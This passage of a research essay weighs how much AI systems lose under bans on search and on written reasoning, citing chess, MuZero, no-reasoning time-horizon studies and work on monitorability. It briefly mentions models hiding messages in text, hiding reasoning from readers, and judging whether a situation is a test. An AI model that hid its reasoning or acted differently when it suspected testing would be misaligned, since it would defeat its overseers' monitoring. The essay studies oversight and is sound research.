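The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people and solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations, including differences between the two pools of players and the network's occasional tactical blunders, which programs punish more reliably than people do. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs were each due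 to a single blunder.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's labels gave every forced mate the same score of 100 percent, so the network might start on a mate in five, switch to a different winning line on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. This is the kind of failure to expect if, as Nate Soares argues, long tasks require returning to the same target. Ruoss and colleagues fixed it by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five looked at least 99 percent winning, so their grandmaster-level player relied on a search program at the end of some games.

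A smaller version of the network did much worse at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

### Does the loss grow with depth?

Ruoss and colleagues plotted puzzle accuracy by difficulty. Stockfish was best at every level, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and their own network was close behind AlphaZero. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports results for a stronger network, a recent Leela model that picks its move in a single pass. It solved 93.9 percent of a general set of 100,000 puzzles but only 60.0 percent of puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2,400 or more.

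They also tested it on forced mates of known length, which measure depth more directly:

| Moves to mate | Solved without search (%) | Implied accuracy on the first move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 58.0 | 75.2 |

The middle column falls partly because longer mates require more correct moves. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each result by the one above it, which assumes, for example, that the position after a correct first move in a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four. Even with this correction, errors on the first move rise from about 1 percent for a mate in two to 25 percent for a mate in five. The mates in one to four came from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same network and reported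 a similar result at four moves, 77.6 percent. But the network solved 70.7 percent of a different set of mates in five, so the size of the last drop depends on the choice of puzzles.

Neither group ran the network with search on the same mates. But Stockfish solved essentially all of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles with 1.5 seconds per position, so search would probably close most of the gap. This is the best evidence from games that removing search hurts performance more on deeper problems. Depth here means the number of dependent moves within one decision, and a person can solve many of these puzzles in minutes.

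Further training recovered a little of the loss. Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself without search for about 2,000 training steps, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent. In 71 percent of the original network's failures, it had ranked the right move second, so most failures could be fixed by moving that move up one place. Training recovered none of the solutions to which the network had given less than about a 5 percent probability. Another version, trained only on puzzles, got better at the deep test positions, solving 68 percent of the hardest puzzles, but lost 258 Elo points in ordinary play.

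### What a larger network can buy back

If the loss were a fixed amount, a developer could make up for it with a bigger network or more training. Increasing Ruoss and colleagues' network from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its tournament rating from 2,025 to 2,259, but doubling the size again added only 40 points.

Networks with more layers, which might be expected to handle deep positions better, did not consistently solve more puzzles when the number of parameters was kept the same. Accuracy was 79.5 percent with eight layers, 81.3 percent with sixteen and 79.5 percent with thirty-two. This doesn't show that the number of layers stops mattering in larger networks, because these networks were small and those with the most layers had to be narrow to stay within the parameter limit.

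Improving the network's design helped more than making it larger. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how the network represents relations between squares, because a bishop affects distant squares on its diagonal more than most of the squares beside it. Their largest network reached a rating of 2,347 in a single pass, using about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' network, whose rating of 2,299 anchored the scale. Their network's rating is still below the 2,470 that AlphaZero's older network reached with 400 simulations, though the comparison is rough because the ratings come from two tournaments with only one shared reference point.

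Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured the trade-off between training and search. He used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board's size changes the game's difficulty. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation could replace about fifteen times as much search computation, down to a search of a single position. At that rate, a player that gives up a search of 64 positions needs about 34 times as much training to stay equally strong.

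The computation needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold with each step in board size. If training could replace search at the same rate on every board, giving up the 64-position search would always set a player back by slightly less than two board sizes, a constant penalty that more training could make up for. If the rate got worse on larger boards, the penalty would grow. Jones measured the rate only on the 9×9 board, so his results don't settle whether it changes with board size. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), later work found that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't settle the question either.

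Jones was at first surprised that training could replace search with so little extra compute, since a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' model depends on the same difference. Because a single board game has much less variety than most jobs, their model suggests that the fifteen-to-ten rate is unusually favourable to doing without search.

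More search also cannot always make up for a smaller network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a much smaller network trained to copy the main one reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. The main network was rated 241 points higher with 10,000 searches per move.

The strongest chess programs in 2026 still search. A new network design added more than 100 points to Leela, according to *Chessformer* (2026), and Leela then beat Stockfish in elite computer tournaments. Better networks strengthen play both with and without search, so players without search keep improving but don't necessarily catch up. Search also helps networks trained by other methods. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), board-game players trained with KLENT became stronger as they ran more simulations per move. *PureTD* (2026) presents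 networks that play backgammon without look-ahead, but for a complete program it recommends choosing the network size and search settings together to get the most strength from a fixed amount of time.

### Which tasks lose the most

Board games might be a special case. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks using MuZero. This successor to AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict the results of its moves instead of receiving the rules. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with search, then compared its scores when it acted with and without search. In the table, 100 percent is the full program's score and 0 is an untrained program's score.

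| Task | Score kept without search when acting (%) |
|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a jointed pendulum, with rare rewards | 32.6 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 55.5 |
| Humanoid: make a simulated body stand up | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game | 92.5 |
| Cheetah: make a simulated animal run | 94.8 |
| Minipacman: a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with varied mazes | 96.8 |
| Hero, an Atari game | 100.3 |

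The median was 90.3 percent. Hamrick and colleagues chose Ms. Pac-Man and Hero because people commonly think they require coordinated behaviour over a long time, yet removing search reduced performance only slightly in one and not at all in the other. Acrobot's rare rewards and Sokoban's irreversible moves are more plausible explanations for a loss than task length, although eight tasks are too few to separate the causes. The percentages can also make a loss look smaller than it is. MuZero solved 97 percent of Sokoban puzzles with search and 85 percent without, so it failed about five times as often without search.

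Search mattered more during training than afterward. A version limited to one step of look-ahead throughout had a median score of 46.7 percent. In Sokoban, a version that used full search to choose its moves during training, but learned from one-step comparisons, made no progress. In these tasks, a rule that banned search only in finished products would therefore reduce performance much less than one that also banned it during training.

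The search used in training rarely had to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited it to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and then tested the networks without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. Unlimited depth helped in Ms. Pac-Man, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, and hurt in Minipacman. These results only concern search depth during training, and a network trained with shallow search might still gain from deep search when it acts.

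More search could also make a trained program worse. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations per move, the median score across tasks fell 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal program, perhaps because errors in the learned predictions built up. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding about planning with inaccurate models. Giving the program an exact simulator more than doubled its score in Ms. Pac-Man, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The simulator made little difference in most of the other tasks.

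They also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, which is one of the main reasons to expect that long tasks need it. They trained Minipacman players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search gave only a very slight improvement, which disappeared once the program ran more than 125 simulations. Search with an exact simulator helped somewhat more, especially for players that had seen few mazes, but the scores stayed well below those of a player trained directly on the new kind of maze. The search relied on the network's judgements of which positions were good, which the network had learned in the old mazes. This supports the objection to Hubinger and colleagues that search is only as good as the evaluations it uses.

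### Search inside the network

Switching off the search program leaves in place any look-ahead the network has learned to do in its own activations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports signs of such look-ahead in an earlier Leela network, which appeared to represent the best moves later in a line of play while choosing the current one.

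Lin and colleagues examined a newer Leela network with fifteen layers. They trained simpler replacement parts that imitate each layer and break its activity into thousands of features, of which about thirty are active on any square. Many features represent something recognizable, such as a square from which the queen can give check. They then removed one feature at a time and recorded how the probability of each move and the activity of later features changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows which features the network's choice depends on.

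In one position, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The interventions showed that the network had detected the bishop supporting the queen and the enemy rook defending nearby. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the excessive weight it gave to a defensive role of one White pawn. The network generally processed several candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate paths. In another position, the researchers found the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described, and could see more of its steps.

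Miłosz and colleagues describe a related finding by Sandmann and colleagues (2025). In puzzles with only one winning move, a Leela network's middle layers often found the move, but its last layers then replaced it with a safer one. Counteracting this preference for safer moves restored most of the suppressed wins.

Considering several candidate moves, weighing them and choosing one comes close to the definition of search used here. The evidence that the network follows sequences of moves is weaker, because it rests partly on individual positions and because Lin and colleagues' replacement parts reproduce the original layers imperfectly. The results don't show that the network explores a tree of possibilities as a search program does. Its fifteen layers are too few to follow a long line one step at a time, which may partly explain why its accuracy drops so much on mates in four and five.

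If networks like these search internally, they comply with a ban on search programs but violate Restriction A, the ban on internal search. Restriction A would then weaken play more than their results suggest, because a network that complied would also lose its learned look-ahead. Measuring that loss would require deleting the look-ahead, leaving everything else intact and having the network play full games. The case studies don't provide that measurement. The same doubt applies to Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban result, because they measured scores and did not test whether the network had learned to plan.

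Game results are also biased in the other direction, because Restriction A would let a chess player write out its candidate lines and compare them in text, which none of the players tested without search could do. A network that complied with A but had no limit on how much it could write might recover much of what the search program had provided. Game results alone can't show which bias is larger. They come closest to measuring the effect of Restriction B combined with a ban on outside search.

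### What does not carry over from games

Some features of games make search look more useful than it would be elsewhere. AlphaZero and Stockfish have the exact rules of the game, so they can examine thousands of continuations without playing them. MuZero learns its own predictive model and still plays at a superhuman level, but it learns that model in games with fixed rules. A customer's reply or the effect of a reorganisation is much harder to predict, so a search over those possibilities would often give misleading results. A chess program can also exploit a single mistake by its opponent. Most obstacles in ordinary work don't come from an opponent, so a system without search might make more errors there and still succeed.

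Games also make networks that play without search look better than they would elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million training games because each one took little compute and ended with a clear winner. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from billions of moves labeled by Stockfish, a stronger player. A company that wants an AI system to run a year-long drug trial has neither millions of completed trials to learn from nor an equivalent of Stockfish to grade each decision. A network can learn the results of planning only if that planning has already been done many times in similar situations.

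Finally, an Elo gap can't be converted into a horizon penalty *k*, because a loss of 566 points indicates how often one chess player would beat another, and there is no established way to translate that into the length of task a system could complete. The chess results do support the idea that removing look-ahead hurts performance more when a single decision depends on a longer chain of moves, but results from games can't show whether long jobs contain many such decisions.

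## How much do language models lose without written reasoning?

Researchers can test Restriction B, the ban on written reasoning, more directly with language models than with board games. They can tell a model to answer immediately, check that it wrote nothing first, and measure how hard a question it can still answer correctly. The questions can come from maths, programming or an agent's decisions, and researchers can express the result in METR's unit, the time a person would need.

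### A horizon of three minutes

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of this kind in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Some questions needed a one-word answer, others a longer text or several rounds of action. To suppress written reasoning, the researchers tailored the instructions to each benchmark and restricted the reply format so that the model had to start with its answer.

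The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some benchmarks came with human times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, estimate the times from examples. The second measure was the length of the shortest reasoning that led o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to a correct answer in eight attempts. They counted this length in tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Then they fitted METR's curve to the results.

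GPT-5.5 had a no-reasoning time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. Since 2019, the horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a complex long-term scheme.

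Task horizons grew about twice as fast with written reasoning as without it. The doubling time without written reasoning was 373 days. For horizons with it, Ward and colleagues use 182 days, taken from METR's software tasks. At these rates, horizons grow 4.0-fold a year with written reasoning and 1.97-fold without it, so the ratio between them roughly doubles every year. The trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

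The twofold figure is uncertain. If the no-reasoning horizon doubled every 167 days, the gap would be closing slowly, and if it doubled every 691 days, the ratio would grow 2.8-fold a year. If the horizon with reasoning doubled every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025, the ratio would grow about 1.7-fold a year. But when Ward and colleagues split their questions by subject, the no-reasoning doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than the 182 days with reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had earlier found a doubling time of nine months for maths alone, and a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. So the gap was very probably widening.

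Dividing one horizon by the other doesn't give the horizon penalty *k*, because the tasks differ. METR's are mostly software jobs in which an agent takes many actions, while most questions in the other set need a single answer. Comparing models on the same questions, Ward and colleagues note that a model without written reasoning rarely solved any that o3-mini couldn't solve with it. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so working without written reasoning seems to have set a leading model back by at least fifteen months on these questions. However, o3-mini had eight attempts, which gave it somewhat of an advantage.

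Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model can do without showing it. The models have learned to reason in writing, so better instructions might raise their scores when they have to answer immediately. A model might also hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text. The first of these biases makes Restriction B appear to reduce performance more than it would if a developer trained a model from the start to answer immediately. However, some of the questions test memory, and a model that remembers an answer does just as well without writing.

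### GPT-6 Astra and a saturated test

Extrapolating the trend gave a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In September 2026, members of the same group tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and estimated that its horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*).

Astra was tested on 37 of the benchmarks with an instruction that put it in "immediate-recall mode", and it produced no reasoning tokens. It scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. Because Astra answered almost every question on those ten correctly, they can't show how hard a question has to be before it fails, and there were too few longer questions to find out.

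As a result, the fitted curve became almost flat. In the earlier example based on METR's figures, a model succeeds on about 12 percent of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, while Astra's curve implies about 35 percent. When success falls this slowly as tasks get longer, small changes in the data move the 50 percent point a long way. To steady the estimate, the researchers invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

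| Data used | Astra's fitted no-reasoning horizon |
|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten invented benchmarks | 19 minutes |
| Short-answer benchmarks without the saturated ones | 9 minutes |
| All 37, including longer answers | 4.1 hours |
| The same, plus ten invented benchmarks | 25 minutes |

A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data justified assigning zeros to the invented benchmarks. Based on the results on shorter tasks, the commenter argued, Astra might well succeed on half the questions in a new benchmark of two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter concluded instead that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would be above eight minutes. One of the researchers replied that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only a minute or two, such as sudoku, so it would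 surely fail on some longer ones too. That's plausible, but it doesn't establish how many invented benchmarks to add, and the estimate depends on that number. With one instead of ten, the median estimate is over an hour.

If Astra must succeed 80 percent of the time, the task length it can handle is much shorter and varies less, at 60 seconds without the invented benchmarks and 90 seconds with them. Anyone who needed reliable answers would still lose a great deal by preventing Astra from reasoning in writing.

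*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) gives a separate estimate, based only on maths, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a student good at competition maths about 40 minutes, and no model tested earlier had got past about 6. The September rerun puts the Institute's figure at 30 minutes. The December figure is probably a revision, but the difference matters little because Astra's horizon on the rerun's competition maths benchmark was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, which includes both.

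Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes 2.3 doublings, and from 3 to 40 takes 3.7. The Institute's figures imply between 2.3 and 2.7 doublings. At the old rate, 2.3 doublings would have taken well over two years, but Astra came about five months after GPT-5.5.

This is weak evidence about the size of the jump. The interval for GPT-5.5, 50 seconds to 62 minutes, contains the whole range the researchers consider likely for Astra, 8 minutes to an hour. Astra's horizon was under three minutes on eight of the sixteen benchmarks that still allowed a usable fit, although those sixteen leave out the benchmarks where it did best. The raw scores are better evidence that there was a jump. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. One model is not enough to judge whether later models will improve at the old rate or a faster one.

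There is reason to expect models to get still better at reasoning without writing. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models do this better when they have become better at predicting text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Some changes to network design also helped. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link with pretraining and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers more than once. If the report is right, Astra can carry out more dependent steps before it answers than its number of layers suggests. Developers have strong reasons to improve pretraining anyway, so models may come to lose less under Restriction B even if nobody works toward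 that.

Models can also gain from meaningless text. In the September rerun, adding 500 counting numbers after each competition maths problem raised Astra's accuracy by 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the model must be using the extra positions for computation. On several other benchmarks the numbers made almost no difference, and on one they lowered the score. A rule against written reasoning would therefore have to specify whether a model may process meaningless text before it answers.

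### Accuracy per step and the length of a job

Most of these results are for single answers, while a long job is a chain of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how accuracy on each step limits the length of the chain. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives the longest run the model can manage:

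*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* at one half, a model that is right 99 percent of the time on each step can complete 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time can complete 693. Each halving of the error rate doubles the number of steps. Horizons can therefore keep doubling at a steady rate while single-step accuracy improves by smaller and smaller amounts, which would look like slowing progress on a test of single steps.

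By the same formula, when errors are rare, the length of the run is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A ban that triples the error rate on every step therefore cuts the run to a third, whether it was 60 steps or 6,000, so *k* is constant, as in the weaker version of premise 2. *k* grows only if the restricted model's error rate rises over the course of the job, or if later steps depend more on what the ban removed.

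Sinha and colleagues tested whether error rates stay constant over the course of a task, using one simple enough for small models. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, the accuracy of even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate on each turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

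To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they chose and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. The effect also appeared in more realistic tests of agents, including one with a simulated online shop.

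Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is a reason for *k* to grow with length under Restriction B, because accumulating mistakes raise the error rate only in models that answer without written reasoning.

But the benefit may not come from the writing itself. The reasoning models had extra training that rewarded correct results, and asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. The reasoning models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues also reduced self-conditioning in an ordinary model by deleting earlier turns from its context. A developer who had to give up written reasoning could have the scaffold delete earlier turns, provided the task doesn't depend on them.

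The loss was larger when the model had to add many numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could not add four numbers correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add more than 100 at that accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The DeepSeek comparison implies a *k* of more than 25, measured in steps, though part of that comes from R1's extra training.

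Planning doesn't help with this task, because the instructions state which words to look up and what to do with the numbers, so the model never has to choose between courses of action. Written reasoning helps because it lets the model record intermediate totals. Restriction B prevents the model from writing down these totals as well as any plans, so a large loss under it can't be attributed to the lack of planning.

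The task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues point out that it gives no credit for corrected mistakes. They also note that a network could in theory add all the numbers in parallel, so the limits they found are specific to particular models and may disappear with different training. Astra's results suggest that these limits are rising. In the September rerun, it followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly without writing anything, on a benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent.

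### Agents that plan never, always or sometimes

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied agents that have to decide what to do in two test environments. The first was Crafter, a simple relative of the game Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights and builds shelter over a long series of moves. The second was a maze-like network of locations in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to turn back from dead ends.

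Researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, different instructions about when to write a plan. One version never planned and only named its next action. Others wrote a new plan on every move, every second move, every fourth move and so on. In both environments, agents that planned at intervals did better than those that never planned and those that planned on every move. In the maze, the agent that planned on every move backtracked most often, apparently because it headed somewhere else with each new plan. The researchers found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a set of text adventure games.

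Paglieri and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A new plan is worth writing when the improvement it brings outweighs the tokens, the delay and the disruption of changing course. An old plan becomes less useful as the situation changes, so how often the agent should replan depends on how quickly that happens and on how good its plans are. Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero performed worse when it searched too much with imperfect predictions.

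Written planning helped only models that had learned to do it well. The researchers recorded 1,024 games played by the larger Llama model and trained two copies of a smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate them. One copy learned from the actions and the written plans, and the other from the same actions with the plans removed. The copy that saw the plans played better. When both then practised Crafter by reinforcement learning, the planning agent kept its lead, learning faster and reaching difficult goals more consistently. But when the researchers skipped the imitation stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, the agent that tried to plan did worse than the one that didn't.

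This evidence suggests that Restriction B causes a moderate loss over a long series of actions. Paglieri and colleagues also mention that on BALROG, a collection of games for testing agents, reasoning models had so far done only slightly better than models that named their next action immediately. An agent that takes hundreds of actions receives the result of each one, which may make up for some of the reasoning it can't write down. The models were small by current standards, though, and none of the agents completed Crafter without human help.

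Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would best fit the horizon argument, which is to run a 2026 model on METR's longest tasks with and without written reasoning, keeping everything else the same. Ward and colleagues added questions with several rounds of action to their set and found roughly the same doubling time, but their questions are much shorter than a day's work. *k* under Restriction B is therefore unknown for long jobs.

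### Where the planning goes

In some of their training runs, Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for every token it spent on plans. Larger penalties made it plan less, but its performance did not drop much. They suggest that the agent had begun to internalise its planning and no longer needed to write the plans down.

If so, an agent can satisfy Restriction B by doing more internal search, which Restriction A forbids. But the agent could also have earned these scores with a reactive policy acquired through enough practice, which would meet both restrictions. Paglieri and colleagues did not examine the network's activations, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

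Researchers have looked for planning inside language models in other settings, most famously in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". These interventions show that the model chose the last word in advance and wrote the line to lead up to it.

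Choosing between two candidate words fits the definition of search fairly well, though on a very small scale. The model looked only one line ahead, and a rhyme is a far simpler goal than a working program. Like Lin and colleagues' work on chess, the study relies on an imperfect copy of the network. The method gave the Anthropic researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

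Other models don't always plan in this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the same kind of poem by improvising one word at a time. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen) studied Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that larger ones were better at preparing for a later word, for example by choosing "an" because "accountant" was coming. Even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. If this ability keeps growing with size, current models may plan internally much more than those researchers have examined, but the published evidence doesn't show this.

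Astra's scores give some hints about what its extra hidden computation does. All these results are without written reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls in few moves | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle that adds arithmetic to sudoku-like rules | 3 | 15 |

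Following a chain of lookups takes several dependent steps but no choice between alternatives, so a model can score perfectly without search. Computers typically solve Sudoku and KenKen by trying possibilities and backtracking from dead ends, so one would expect bigger gains on these puzzles if Astra had acquired a general ability to search internally. The chess and Tower of London results suggest that Astra may have this ability, since looking several moves ahead helps with both. But a network can also solve many chess puzzles by recognising patterns, and scores alone can't show which method Astra uses.

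### What this implies for a ban on internal search

The no-reasoning horizon measures everything a model can do in its activations, including recall, arithmetic, following chains and any search. Restriction A would remove only the search. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to perhaps 30 means that a model loses less under Restriction B, because less of its ability depends on writing. How much it would lose under Restriction A depends on how much of the new ability is search. It would lose more than GPT-5.5 would have if most of the new ability is search, but about as much if most of it is better recall and longer chains.

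That loss might be mainly one of speed. A model that may not compare options internally can still compare them in writing, and Ward and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much text that would take. Three minutes of human work corresponded to about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens, or 500 per minute, so 15 to 40 minutes' worth would take 7,500 to 20,000 tokens. That is not much text for one important decision, but an agent that deliberated this much before each of 500 actions would write 3.75 to 10 million tokens. Most actions in a long job probably need far less deliberation, and Paglieri and colleagues' results suggest that deliberating before every one would be a mistake.

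The estimate assumes that a model can write out its hidden search without losing anything, which may be false. In the rhyme example, the model would have to list its candidate words before starting the line, which seems easy. But a judgement that draws on thousands of weak associations at once may have no short written equivalent.

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how much Restriction A reduces a model's performance. To measure this, researchers would have to disable only the search, as with the chess networks, and then let the model write freely while it attempts tasks of different lengths. The rhyme study disabled one planned word in one line of verse, and the model's replacement line still rhymed.

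## Can long tasks be done without a system that plans far ahead?

Large organisations finish projects that last for years by assigning people short tasks. AI developers can do something similar through decomposition, which means splitting a long task into short pieces that models carry out separately. People, ordinary software or a written document can supply the plan.

If this works, a ban on planning need not add proportionally more work as jobs get longer. In the earlier example, a restriction cut a model's success rate on ten-minute tasks from 97 to 89 percent. Suppose a month-long job divides into ten-minute pieces, and a reliable check identifies failed pieces so the model can redo them. The unrestricted model needs about 1.03 attempts per piece and the restricted one about 1.12. The ban then adds roughly 9 percent to the work, however many pieces the job has.

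### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took decomposition about as far as it can go. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER had to get every one right. In earlier experiments, single models producing the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

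MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move. Each call includes the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passes these on to the next call. Because no call includes the earlier history, a model's past mistakes can't make it more error-prone the way they did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

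The program also puts each move to a vote. It collects answers until one of them has *v* more votes than any other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its errors agree on the same wrong answer. The vote then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*v*)

The model used in the full run made roughly one error per thousand moves. At that rate, taking the first answer every time would produce about a thousand wrong moves. Waiting until one answer led by two votes would reduce that to about one wrong move, and waiting for a lead of three would leave about a one in a thousand chance of any error. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

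Each move therefore took a little over three model responses, or just over three million in total. By the same formula, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four, so the number of responses per move grows very slowly. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, the total computation would nearly double, but with ten thousand moves per call it would rise about 15,000-fold, because almost no answer would be free of errors.

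Small models gave the best value. The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of those tested, but gpt-4.1-mini, which isn't specially trained for reasoning, had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, was even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that an expensive reasoning model would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never made a mistake.

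Although the model is called "non-reasoning" because of how it was trained, even its shortest responses contained about 250 tokens of step-by-step working. MAKER is therefore not evidence that long tasks can be done under Restriction B, the ban on written reasoning.

Voting works only if the calls don't repeatedly make the same mistake. MAKER reduces shared mistakes by discarding badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens. It sets a length limit because the error rate rose to about 10 percent once a response passed about 700 tokens. One move still took 18 votes because several calls read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. If a shared mistake is more common than the right answer, requiring a bigger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

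### Who supplied the strategy?

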